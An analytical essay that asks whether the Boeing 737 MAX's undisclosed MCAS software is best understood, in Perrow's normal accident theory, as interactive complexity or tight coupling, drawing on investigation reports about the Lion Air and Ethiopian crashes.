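# Hidden Automation in Perrow's Terms: Interactive Complexity or Tight Coupling

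## Perrow's two dimensions and what MCAS did

Normal accident theory is an account of why some technologies fail badly even when competent people run them with care. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, developed it after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984, later edition 1999). He traced such accidents to two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in unplanned or unexpected ways that operators cannot readily see or understand. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so a disturbance in one part quickly affects the next and is hard to recover from.

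Undisclosed automated authority is the power of an automatic function to act on a system when nobody has told the people responsible for that system that the function exists or how far it reaches. It is not obvious whether this is a matter of interactive complexity or tight coupling. The central case is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing told hardly any of those pilots about the software. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. A crew in that position lacks both understanding, which sounds like complexity, and time, which sounds like coupling. This section starts with Perrow's own definitions because they are wider in some places and narrower in others than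 the usual summaries.

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow begins with interactions, the ways one part of a system acts on another. Linear interactions follow an expected and visible sequence. Complex interactions involve branching paths, feedback loops and jumps from one sequence to another. One of Perrow's examples is the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which scraped a submerged wreck in the Mississippi near New Orleans. The gash happened to open where a cargo tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past a shaft seal into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. The oil reached the engine room because the rooms were next to each other, though no one had designed a path between the cargo and the engines.

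Complex interactions can be deliberate. Perrow writes that they may be "unintended ones, or intended but unfamiliar ones". He imagines an engineer who makes it possible to pipe demineralized water into a reactor's containment building for maintenance, but crews use the link so seldom that they forget about it. An event outside the normal sequence can also be easy to understand. When a crane's cable fails above a boiler, the operator knows exactly what comes next, so Perrow does not count the event as complex. Both points matter for MCAS, which Boeing's engineers installed on purpose.

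Coupling concerns time and give. Perrow took the term from mechanics, where, in a line that HiddenCove's *When Accidents Are Normal* quotes, it means "no slack or buffer or give between two items". In a loosely coupled system people can wait, change the order of the steps, or find a substitute on the spot. In a tightly coupled one they mostly have to make do with whatever buffers the designers thought of in advance. (Mostly, because some improvisation is possible. At Three Mile Island the operators kept coolant moving with two pumps that nobody had designed for cooling the core. One failed rather quickly and the other ran for days.)

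Perrow condensed both dimensions into a list of marks, which he reprinted in a 2001 encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*:

| Dimension | Complex or tight | Linear or loose |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Parts close together | Parts far apart |
| | Common-mode connections | Dedicated connections |
| | Interconnected subsystems | Segregated subsystems |
| | Limited substitutions | Easy substitutions |
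| | Feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| | Multiple, interacting controls | Single-purpose, separate controls |
| | Indirect information | Direct information |
| | Limited understanding | Extensive understanding |
| Coupling | No delays possible | Delays possible |
| | Fixed sequences | Order can change |
| | One method only | Alternative methods |
| | Little slack in supplies, equipment, staff | Slack available |
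| | Buffers only by design | Buffers also by luck |
| | Substitutes only by design | Substitutes also by luck |

One mark of complexity is a common-mode connection, a part that serves several functions, so that its failure disturbs all of them at once. Another is indirect information, which means that operators see a sign of what is happening rather than the event itself. At Three Mile Island, they could see what the automatic system had told a valve to do but could not tell what the valve had actually done. A third is limited understanding, which covers gaps in what anyone knows about the process. At one chemical plant, the start-up procedure was based on the assumption that a cut in fuel gas pressure would directly affect the temperature of the gas leaving a furnace. This was false over part of the range, so an operator who watched only the temperature could easily misjudge the cut.

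Perrow warns against using these distinctions to sort systems into strict categories. He says that even the most complex systems consist mainly of linear interactions, and that, strictly speaking, "linear" and "complex" describe only interactions, not whole systems.

### The chart, and who should decide

Perrow drew a chart with complexity on one axis and coupling on the other, which makes four cells. A dam is linear and tightly coupled, so when part of it fails, people understand what is happening but may be unable to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because somebody can stand in for an absent dean. Assembly-line production is linear and fairly loosely coupled. Perrow put nuclear plants, chemical plants and aircraft in the dangerous cell, which combines complexity with tight coupling.

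The chart alone cannot classify MCAS, because an airliner is already interactively complex and tightly coupled before anyone adds hidden software to it. But we can ask which of these properties the hidden software made worse. That is a fair question within Perrow's theory, since he remarks that complexity belongs to interactions.

The answer matters in practice because Perrow thought the two properties call for opposite arrangements of authority. Tight coupling favors centralization, because processes run fast and in a fixed order, and only the top levels have a complete view of the system. Complexity favors decentralization, because only the people close to the machinery can make sense of an odd interaction between small failures. A system with both properties needs both at once, which *Accidents, Normal* calls difficult and perhaps impossible. Perrow notes in his book that much engineering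 logic favors centralization, on the grounds that people near the disturbance are too slow or too confused, so designers should hand their tasks to machines. MCAS fits that pattern, since Boeing's engineers decided years in advance when the nose should go down. Giving crews knowledge and discretion is the natural remedy if the trouble with hidden automation is complexity, but if the trouble is coupling, knowledge will help less than a weaker or slower machine would.

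Perrow says the two properties together produce system accidents, or normal accidents, in which several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated. By "normal" he means inevitable given the system, however rare, a view that *Beyond Normal Accidents* calls needlessly pessimistic. Three Mile Island involved four failures. Three had happened before, and operators could easily have handled any of the four on its own. A component failure accident, by contrast, consists of one or more failures linked in an expected sequence. Such accidents are far more common, and people can prevent them.

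Perrow applied this distinction strictly. He declined to call Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl or the Exxon Valdez true system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes in all of them. In his purest case, nobody did anything seriously wrong, and it is far from clear that the MAX crashes meet that standard.

### How MCAS worked

The fullest account of the software's development is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after receiving about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines and others. It is harsh toward Boeing, but it quotes the internal documents at length.

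In 2011 Boeing decided to put larger engines on the existing 737 to compete with a new, more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320. The 737's airframe dates from the 1960s and sits so low that the previous generation's engines had only 17 inches of clearance, so the new engines had to go further forward and higher up. As a result, at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), engine thrust tended to push the nose higher still, toward a stall, in which the wings lose their lift. In a tight, high-speed turn that the FAA requires for certification, test pilots who pulled back on the control column also felt its resistance slacken, although the rules call for a smooth feel. Boeing tried small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not fix the problem, so it turned to software. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) describes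 the software's purpose as keeping the MAX's handling consistent with that of earlier 737s.

MCAS acted on the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally raise and lower the nose with the elevator, a hinged surface behind the stabilizer that moves with the control column. They adjust ("trim") the stabilizer so they do not have to hold the column against a constant force. A stabilizer far out of trim can overpower the elevator.

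As certified, MCAS could act only with the autopilot off and the flaps up. The flight control computer took the angle of attack from a vane on the fuselage. The MAX has two of these sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time, switched sides from flight to flight, and did not check one against the other. When the reading from the sensor in use was too high, MCAS moved the stabilizer by as much as 2.5 degrees to bring the nose down. The Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) gives a figure from Boeing's safety assessment of up to 0.81 degrees in three seconds. At that rate, 0.27 degrees a second, the full movement would take a little over nine seconds.

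The Seattle Times explains that a pilot could move the stabilizer back with thumb switches on the control column or cut power to its motor with a pair of switches between the seats. The thumb switches did not disable MCAS, which could start again from wherever the pilot had left the stabilizer if the sensor still reported a high angle. The 2.5-degree limit therefore applied to each activation, not the total movement, and a sensor stuck at a false high reading could trigger MCAS repeatedly. This happened more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

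### How its authority grew

MCAS was first designed to move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees, and only when speed, angle of attack and G-force were all high, a combination that airline flights hardly ever meet. Then test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. According to the Anchorage Daily News, Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had considered only a three-second movement in its safety assessment, about a third of the new limit, and had not considered repeated activations.

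Boeing had earlier built a version of MCAS for the KC-46, an Air Force tanker, with four safeguards that the MAX version lacked. The tanker's MCAS uses data from at least two sensors, moves the stabilizer only once per activation, and has limited power to push the nose down. The pilot can also switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could mislead MCAS. In June 2016 a test pilot found that MCAS was undoing his attempts to trim, and another engineer asked what a faulty sensor would do. A colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Someone else in the discussion foresaw that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up badly out of trim, but did not consider this a safety issue. A review meeting on June 22 concluded that no redesign was needed. Boeing later told the House Committee on Transportation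 and Infrastructure that its experts had expected crews to manage the condition with well-understood techniques. It assumed that an unwanted MCAS activation would look like a runaway stabilizer, a failure for which pilots have a checklist, and that pilots would respond within about four seconds.

### Three ways of being hidden

It helps to separate three things that people usually combine when they call MCAS "hidden": the function's existence, its strength, and its activity at a given moment. Different people were unaware of each.

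The existence of MCAS was hidden mainly from pilots. In 2013 a group of Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as new might mean "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to use the name only inside the company and to describe the function to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an older automatic system that also moves the stabilizer. This was technically true, as the committee staff concede and the FAA board's own description confirms. It also suited Boeing, which wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training. Airlines knew somewhat more. Southwest received a presentation in July 2014 with two slides on what MCAS was for and when it would act, though these predated the redesign. On March 30, 2016, a few hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let Boeing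 delete MCAS from the flight crew operations manual, and the FAA agreed. The committee staff could not establish whether he knew of the redesign when he wrote. Pilots' unions at American and Southwest maintain that their members learned of the function only after the Lion Air crash. Boeing described MCAS in a message to operators on November 10, 2018, twelve days after that crash and four months before the Ethiopian one.

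The FAA knew that MCAS existed but did not fully understand how powerful it was. Boeing insists that it repeatedly named the system to the agency and called it new. But an international panel of aviation authorities, quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that the certification documents would not have made FAA technical staff aware of the function's inputs or the limits of its authority. Boeing did not update some of those documents after it expanded MCAS. The company replies that it told the FAA about the wider speed range on numerous occasions and that FAA personnel saw the new version in flight tests. Both accounts can be true, because the information went to disconnected groups, and the official who approved deleting MCAS from the manual did not know about the redesign. The FAA also never saw a 2012 simulator result in which a Boeing test pilot took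 more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the outcome "catastrophic". Even within Boeing, the MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or that it could act repeatedly.

Even a pilot who had read everything about MCAS could still fail to recognize when it was active. Boeing considered and rejected a cockpit light for the function. This decision is sometimes given too much weight, since the light would have come on when MCAS failed to activate, not when it activated unnecessarily. It would at least have told pilots that MCAS existed. Pilots could see that the stabilizer was moving, because a trim wheel beside them turns with it. But speed trim also moves the stabilizer, and nothing in the cockpit showed what was causing the movement. Indonesian investigators thought that a crew unaware of MCAS might well mistake it for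 speed trim.

The bad sensor reading was also hard to detect. The MAX should have shown the message AOA DISAGREE whenever its two angle-of-attack sensors differed. The FAA board found that Boeing had meant this message to be standard on every aircraft but had mistakenly made it depend on an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not bought.

### What the question is

In all these senses, "hidden" describes what particular people know, whereas Perrow's two dimensions describe the system. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, from the German research group RVS, makes a related observation: complexity and coupling are states, an accident is an event, and a state by itself does not produce an event. If Boeing had sent every MAX pilot a complete description of MCAS on the day the aircraft entered service, but had not changed the code, the stabilizer would have moved just as far and just as fast on the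 reading of the same single sensor. By that test, neither disclosing MCAS nor keeping it secret changes the aircraft's position on Perrow's chart.

Perrow's theory includes what people know about a system. He lists "limited understanding" among the marks of a complex system, and his definition of a complex interaction includes the word "unfamiliar". He also counts procedures and operators as components of a system, along with design and equipment, so a page missing from a manual may be a fact about the system. It remains to be settled whether not telling operators about an automatic function changes how the parts of the system interact, changes how much slack remains once they do, or falls outside both dimensions and makes either one more dangerous.

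## The case for interactive complexity

The argument that hidden automation is a form of interactive complexity starts with the fact that MCAS used the same sensor readings as other systems. It took its angle of attack from one of two small vanes on the aircraft's nose. On the Lion Air flight that crashed, the left vane read about 20 degrees higher than the right. On the Ethiopian flight, the left reading rose to 74.5 degrees shortly after liftoff, about 59 degrees above the right. These figures come from the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation board on how Boeing had assessed MCAS.

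### One vane, many symptoms

On both flights the false reading set off the captain's stick shaker, a motor that rattles the control column to warn of a stall. It also made the captain's airspeed and altitude read lower than the first officer's, because the air data computers use the angle of attack to correct the pressures from which they calculate both. Messages appeared indicating that the readings disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, the same false reading triggered MCAS.

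Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA (2018) issued an emergency directive that listed nine possible effects of a single erroneous angle-of-attack input:

| Effect in the cockpit | What it would ordinarily suggest |
|---|---|
| Stick shaker on one side | The aircraft is close to a stall |
| Minimum speed bar on one side | The aircraft is flying too slowly |
| IAS DISAGREE | The two airspeed readings differ |
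| ALT DISAGREE | The two altitude readings differ |
| AOA DISAGREE (if the airline had the option) | The two vanes differ |
| FEEL DIFF PRESS light | A fault in the mechanism that gives the column its artificial resistance |
| Autopilot disengages | A fault in the autopilot or its data |
| Autopilot will not engage | The same |
| Increasing nose-down control forces | The stabilizer is out of trim |

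Not all of these appear every time. MCAS causes the last one, though the list does not name it.

In Perrow's terms, the vane is a common-mode connection, as it already was on the previous 737. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that examined the MAX's certification, points out in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing had not changed the angle-of-attack system. MCAS added a connection from the vane to the stabilizer.

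That branch also looped back into the rest of the aircraft. MCAS worked only with the autopilot off, and a bad vane could disengage the autopilot or prevent the crew from engaging it. So the fault that triggered MCAS could also keep the crew from using the autopilot to stop it. The pilots' corrections fed back into MCAS too. If they trimmed the nose up while the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later. Lowering the flaps would have stopped MCAS, but a pilot who had never heard of it had no reason to connect the flap lever with the trim. Perrow lists both feedback loops and multiple interacting controls as marks of complexity.

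### What the crew could not expect

Perrow's definition covers interactions that are intended but unfamiliar. Boeing's engineers had designed the link from the vane to the stabilizer, so they expected it, but it was unfamiliar to pilots because Boeing had not told them about it.

A pilot who knew the older 737 well and had read everything Boeing supplied about the MAX would know that a faulty vane can shake the column and make the airspeed reading unreliable, and that a stuck switch or a short circuit can make the stabilizer run away. Nothing in the manuals connects the two problems. If both seemed to happen within a couple of minutes of takeoff, this pilot would have to suppose that two unrelated things had broken at once, while a pilot who knew about MCAS could trace both to one vane.

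The checklists were also separate. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's accident investigators on the Lion Air crash, reproduces one checklist for disagreeing airspeeds, a five-page one for unreliable airspeed, and a third for disagreeing altitudes. The procedure that would have dealt with MCAS was a fourth checklist, for a runaway stabilizer.

Pilots could mistake the stabilizer's movement for the normal operation of speed trim. According to the aviation website Code7700, speed trim is meant for hand flying at high thrust in a light aircraft whose center of gravity is far back. Pilots often hand fly at high thrust just after takeoff, so a 737 pilot is used to seeing the trim wheel turn by itself then. Boeing had told the NTSB that pilots would readily recognize an unwanted trim input from the wheel's movement, among other cues. But that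 movement is a poor sign of a fault, because the wheel also turns by itself on normal flights.

MCAS resembled speed trim only up to a point. Code7700 describes the MCAS inputs as double-speed, and the force needed to hold the nose up grew with every movement that the pilots did not fully reverse. So the resemblance better explains how a crew could overlook the first activation than the tenth. But by then MCAS did not look much like a runaway stabilizer either. Boeing had expected pilots to recognize a runaway from continuous nose-down movement, whereas MCAS stopped whenever they trimmed against it and then started again.

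The Indonesian investigators' conclusion is close to Perrow's definition of a complex interaction. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes their finding that the malfunction led to interactions between aircraft and crew that the pilots "did not understand or know how to resolve". According to the Anchorage Daily News, the investigators also found that the lack of information about MCAS in manuals and training made it hard for the crew to diagnose the problem and apply the right procedures.

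### An interaction nobody had examined

Boeing understood the connection only in pieces, though the argument so far has assumed that Boeing understood it and pilots did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the certification documents did not treat MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Boeing had spread the safety analyses over several documents and reused parts of the older 737's assessment without enough checking.

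The panel's details show how reviewers can miss a connection that looks obvious on a diagram. Under the rules for modified aircraft, the FAA looks at the manufacturer's changes and the areas they affect. The vanes fell outside the review because Boeing had not changed them and MCAS did not affect them, even though they affected MCAS. Panel members recommended that the FAA also look at "areas affecting a change".

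Boeing's failure analysis missed the problem for a different reason. For angle-of-attack failures, it considered only the worst case, in which one vane is lost and the other is wrong. Boeing had already rated that case as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. As a result, it did not reassess the milder case, with one bad vane and one good one, which occurred on both accident flights. The system safety assessment was also out of date, because it stopped at Revision C of the software requirements, before Boeing added the low-speed values, and the aircraft entered service with Revision E.

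The NTSB found a similar gap in Boeing's simulator tests. To see how pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, Boeing moved the simulated stabilizer at the rate and for the time that MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and noticed the nose going down. Boeing told the board that it wanted to study the response to the movement whatever its cause, so it did not simulate a failed vane. The test pilots therefore had no stick shaker or disagreement messages. The board concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. It cited research showing that competing alerts can narrow attention and lead people to respond late or in the wrong order. The international panel similarly warned that the other effects of a bad vane might distract a crew from noticing the trim.

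This is good evidence that MCAS made the MAX more interactively complex, but weaker evidence about the effect of secrecy. A crew that knew all about MCAS would have faced the same rattling column and the same messages. The NTSB compares the MAX crews' situation with that of Air France flight 447 in 2009, whose pilots could not work out from a succession of failure messages what had gone wrong. Their trouble began with blocked airspeed probes rather than an undocumented function.

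Still, knowing about MCAS would have helped a crew make sense of the alerts. The board says the accident crews lacked tools to identify the most effective response, and it recommended that the FAA develop standards for systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action. A paragraph about MCAS in the manual would have been a very crude tool of that kind. Pilots could have learned from it that the alerts and the trim movement might have the same cause, though it would not have stopped any of the alerts.

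### More software, or features that interact

Gregory Travis, a software developer and private pilot, connected the MAX with "normal failure" four weeks after the Ethiopian crash. His *The Case of the 737 MAX* (2019) does not mention Perrow by name, but a later version in *IEEE Spectrum* apparently did. A reader's comment under Schneier's *Excellent Analysis of the Boeing 737 Max Software Problems* (2019), a blog post praising the article, commends Travis for referring to *Normal Accidents*.

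Travis argues that failures become more "normal" as systems become more complex, and that additions meant to improve safety bring diminishing benefits and eventually do harm. He wanted Boeing to remove MCAS altogether. His version of Perrow's theory is loose. He treats complexity mostly as an amount that grows as engineers put more software between the pilot and the aircraft, and he leaves out coupling. He also calls the Challenger disaster a textbook case of normal failure, although Perrow refused to count it as a true system accident. Ladkin (2019), in *IEEE Spectrum article on the Boeing 737 MAX*, criticizes Travis's technical mistakes, mostly about aerodynamics, and doubts that the programmers were to blame.

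The essay is more useful on disclosure, where Travis compares the MAX with his own 1979 Cessna. He had just fitted the Cessna with an autopilot that can move the trim and that watches for a stall even when he is flying by hand, so he had added a hazard rather like MCAS. But the autopilot came with several pounds of documents that he must carry on every flight, with instructions for recognizing a trim runaway and repeated reminders of which circuit breaker to pull. The comparison is suggestive, but the Cessna's autopilot also checks its data against a second source and goes offline if they disagree, and a pilot can easily overpower it. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the added safety comes from the documents.

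In *A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair*, Bergstra and Burgess (2019) define the problem in terms closer to Perrow's. They use Promise Theory, which describes a system as a set of agents making promises to one another. Each promise has a scope, which is the set of people who know about it. In their reconstruction, one of Boeing's promises to the FAA was that MCAS would work without pilots needing to know it existed. Pilots and airlines were outside the scope of that promise.

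They call the MAX's trouble a feature interaction, in which promises depend on one another. Their list has six items:

- MCAS trimmed repeatedly, whatever the pilots did to correct it.
- It relied on a single vane.
- Pilots could no longer stop a runaway by pulling on the column, as they could on the older 737.
- If they cut power to the trim motor too late, the hand wheel might be too heavy to turn.
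- They were not warned that the vanes disagreed.
- Their simulators did not include MCAS.

The missing warning matters most for secrecy. Bergstra and Burgess argue that a message about disagreeing vanes would not have helped pilots unless they knew that a bad vane could affect MCAS. If so, hiding MCAS would also have made the warning useless. But they go too far in presenting the missing message as a deliberate way to spare pilots from information overload. According to the Anchorage Daily News, Indonesian investigators attributed the missing warning to a software error that Boeing had failed to detect. Bergstra and Burgess were outsiders working from public discussion, and they say that their method lets them set out a position without providing evidence for it. Their account is more useful as an analysis of how the features could combine than as a record of what Boeing intended.

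### The objection that this was a simple chain

The failure was simpler than this may make it sound. A vane sent a wrong number to a computer, and the computer moved the stabilizer. These three parts acted in sequence, as Boeing had connected them. A Boeing engineer had raised the danger in 2015, so seeing it did not require a theory of complexity. Bergstra and Burgess themselves remark that a simple count would have exposed the flaw, since two vanes supplied data and MCAS accepted data from only one.

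In a sequel, *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm*, Bergstra and Burgess (2020) go further and argue that feature interaction is a classic problem that software engineers must always look out for. They are unconvinced that the affair was too complex to count as a software engineering problem, because "being overwhelmed by complexity is the default state".

Many effects from one cause can still be linear if each follows in an expected way, as when a power cut puts out every lamp in a house. The long list of alerts is therefore not enough to show complexity in Perrow's sense, which requires the separate chains of effects to interact.

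Some of them did interact inside the aircraft. A bad vane could disable the autopilot, for example, and the trim switches held MCAS off for only five seconds. But these loops are short, and an engineer with the right documents could trace them without much trouble. If complexity means that the design itself is hard to follow, the objection mostly succeeds.

The better reply is that Perrow's definition concerns what operators can see and understand. Lamps that go out together are easy to understand because everyone knows they share a circuit. Suppose an electrician had also put the front door lock on that circuit and told nobody. A resident who came home to a dark house and a jammed door would probably blame the key. The wiring would still be simple, but the resident would face an interaction that was neither visible nor expected.

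The Joint Authorities Technical Review makes a similar distinction, calling a system "complicated" if cause and effect are linear and "complex" if small causes can have very large effects. It says the aircraft alone may be only complicated, but the aircraft with its crew is complex. This gives the reply limited support, because every airliner has a crew, so the distinction cannot separate a MAX whose pilots know about MCAS from one whose pilots do not. The panel's more relevant finding, on the manual, is that information about how MCAS works and can fail is critical for pilots to understand the system, given its links to the trim and the vanes.

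### Complex for whom?

The problem with this reply is that if complexity depends on what operators can understand, the same aircraft can be linear for the engineer who designed MCAS and complex for the pilot who flies it. When Boeing described MCAS to operators in November 2018, the MAX would have become less complex for the people who read the message, even though the aircraft had not changed. Placing a machine on Perrow's chart would then require specifying whose understanding of it is meant.

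It would also become too easy to make a machine complex. Someone could add a concealed brake to a hand-cranked winch, remove the page about it from the manual, and so move the winch toward the nuclear plant's end of Perrow's chart. Perrow wanted to explain why some technologies are prone to system accidents and others are not, and a property that depends on whether a page is in the manual does little to explain that. It also doesn't fit his claim that such accidents are inevitable, because if a missing page made the MAX complex, Boeing could have fixed the problem by printing the page.

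We can avoid part of this problem by judging complexity from the standpoint of a qualified pilot who has studied everything the manufacturer supplies. Complexity then depends on the documents rather than on how diligent a particular pilot is, and Perrow already counts procedures as part of the system. By this standard, leaving MCAS out of the manual made the MAX more complex.

But the missing manual page might not have explained much. Boeing could have told pilots in 2017 that MCAS moves the stabilizer at high angles of attack, but it could hardly have described what a false activation looks like among all the other alerts, because it had never tested that. A more honest manual would have removed only the complexity that came from Boeing's secrecy, not the complexity that came from its own ignorance.

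The claim that hidden automation is interactively complex also risks being true merely by definition. If "complex" means complex to a pilot who has read the manual, almost any powerful function that the manual omits will qualify. The claim is informative only if it leads to a prediction that could turn out false. The obvious prediction is that crews who know about a function will cope better when it fails than crews who do not.

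## The case for tight coupling

On the tight-coupling view, hidden automation is dangerous mainly because it removes slack. A crew may know what has gone wrong and still run out of time, as in Perrow's example of a failing dam. MCAS moved the stabilizer quickly and repeatedly, and it disabled one of the defenses that pilots had on earlier 737s. Boeing had not told pilots about these changes, so they could not allow for having less time and fewer options.

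Nobody seems to have argued in print that coupling alone explains the danger of MCAS. The case has to be reconstructed from Perrow's list of the marks of tight coupling and from engineers and investigators who mostly do not mention him. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow says that people cannot turn tightly coupled processes off. MCAS fits this only partly, since pilots had the cutout switches. How much slack they had depends on how useful those switches were to a crew that had never heard of MCAS.

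### Perrow's marks applied to MCAS

The first feature of tight coupling on Perrow's list is a process that cannot be delayed. MCAS started as soon as the angle-of-attack reading passed a threshold, without any confirmation from the crew. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing avionics engineer, reports on his blog Satcom Guru that MCAS ran the trim motor at 0.27 degrees a second, three times the autopilot's rate with the flaps up. The pilots' thumb switches moved the stabilizer at only 0.2 degrees a second, so they needed about twelve and a half seconds to undo nine seconds of MCAS trim. The five-second pause after each correction gave them some slack, but not much when they also had several warnings to sort out.

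The order of the steps mattered too. The NTSB explains that the cutout switches disconnect the trim motor from the pilots' thumb switches as well as from the automatic systems. A crew therefore had to trim the nose back up before cutting the power. If they cut the power first, they stopped MCAS but were left with a stabilizer out of trim and only a hand wheel to move it. They could restore the power, but that would bring MCAS back. The FAA's emergency directive after the Lion Air crash said that pilots "can" use electric trim before cutting the power. Lemme thinks it should have told them to do so.

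"One method only" fits less well, since pilots could interrupt MCAS by using the thumb switches or cutout switches, extending the flaps, or grabbing the trim wheel. But no single one of these actions both reversed the stabilizer movement and stopped MCAS permanently.

Perrow's next mark is a lack of slack in supplies, equipment and staff. The pilot's slack is the elevator's remaining power to hold the nose up, and each activation that the crew did not fully reverse used up some of it. Boeing had considered repeated activations and, according to a presentation that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained, "deemed" them no worse than a single one. It assumed that pilots would trim the aircraft fully after each activation, so that the next would start with the aircraft back in trim.

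Much depends on this assumption. Suppose MCAS moves the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees and the pilot holds the thumb switch for three seconds, which restores 0.6 degrees. Five seconds later, MCAS adds another 2.5 degrees and the pilot makes another three-second correction. After about half a minute, the stabilizer is 3.8 degrees out of trim, although the pilot has responded to every activation. When Indonesian investigators tried two full activations without corrections in a simulator, one participant described the force on the column as "too heavy". The bad vane also made the column heavier because the aircraft stiffens it when the readings indicate a stall.

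The last two marks of tight coupling on the list are that buffers and substitutes exist only if designers planned them in advance. The obvious buffer against a faulty vane is a comparison with the other one. Boeing could have built this without new computers, since each flight control computer on the 737 already had two processors, one to issue commands and one to monitor them. Lemme points out that the speed trim system on the 757 and 747-400 uses two processors with independent air data, and either can stop a malfunction. On the MAX, one processor could move the stabilizer using data from one vane.

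Boeing's hazard ratings allowed it to rely on pilots responding quickly instead of adding a second sensor. It rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would respond in time, and a single sensor is acceptable for a major hazard. Closer to a stall, it rated the same failure "hazardous", which ordinarily permits no more than one failure in ten million flight hours. A single sensor cannot meet that standard. But Boeing put the chance of an aircraft being that close to a stall at one in a thousand, so it multiplied the permitted rate by a thousand and accepted one failure in 10,000 hours. Lemme objects that a false activation near a stall is just as dangerous however seldom aircraft get that close. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, as quoted by Satcom Guru, also called this a nonstandard use of the FAA's guidance.

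### The column cutout

On earlier 737s, and on Boeing's other airliners from the 707 to the 767, a pilot could stop a runaway stabilizer by instinct. If the stabilizer began to push the nose down, the pilot pulled back on the column, and once the column had moved far enough, the aft column cutout switch stopped the trim motor. (A forward cutout did the same when a pilot pushed against nose-up trim.) The cutout also limited how far out of trim the aircraft could get. According to Satcom Guru, if engineers set the switch to trip at half the column's travel, the pilot still had the other half available, whatever had caused the runaway. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, recommend interlocks and decoupling as alternatives to adding more redundant parts. The column cutout was such an interlock, and it worked without the pilot having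 to diagnose the problem.

Boeing wanted MCAS to act while a pilot was pulling back in a tight turn or near a stall, which is when the cutout would have stopped it. So whenever MCAS was operating, the flight control computer sent a signal that bypassed the aft switch. A second signal let the motor run at its higher speed with the flaps up.

Boeing's safety analysis included a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine, for a stabilizer runaway that the column cutout switch would not stop. The analysts estimated a probability of less than one in a billion that faulty inputs would make the computer mistakenly send the signal to bypass the switch. But as Lemme reads it, the analysis treated any angle-of-attack reading in valid form as accurate, so a vane that read 20 degrees too high would not have counted as a faulty input.

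Boeing did not tell pilots about the bypass, even in its first descriptions of MCAS. Its message to operators of November 10, 2018, explained how far and how fast MCAS moved the stabilizer and how to oppose it, but did not mention that pulling back on the column would no longer stop the motor. The FAA's directive, issued three days earlier, advised crews about trim that moves when they relax the column. Lemme notes that this refers to the cutout, which would not have been active against MCAS. A pilot could have read both documents closely and still believed that the cutout remained as a buffer.

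This is the best evidence for the coupling view, because Boeing removed a specific piece of slack without telling the people who relied on it. Indonesian investigators found that the crews of Lion Air 610 and of the aircraft's previous flight both began pulling on the column within two or three seconds. On an older 737, a firm enough pull would have stopped the stabilizer immediately. It is harder to say how much time the crews lost to a false belief about the cutout, since both also went on to use the thumb switches.

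### Four seconds and ten seconds

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds, taking one second to notice the problem and three to act. In that time MCAS would move the stabilizer a little over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

The three-second allowance for pilots to react had a weak basis. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes the Joint Authorities Technical Review's finding that no studies supported the FAA's guidance on pilots' recognition and reaction times. The panel cited guidance from 1968 and traced the allowance to a period when crews constantly monitored their autopilots. It also noted that the FAA wrote the guidance for test pilots on test flights, but manufacturers seemed to use it as a design assumption. On earlier aircraft, the pilot only had to pull the column far enough to trigger the cutout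 within those three seconds. Satcom Guru points out that with MCAS the pilot had to pull the column and use the thumb switches in the same time.

The FAA requires manufacturers to show that an aircraft remains controllable after the trim has run for three seconds, and Boeing's figure for that movement was also too low. Boeing used the ordinary rate of 0.2 degrees a second, which gives 0.6 degrees, rather than MCAS's own rate, which gives 0.81. MCAS could add 2.5 degrees in one activation, far more than either figure.

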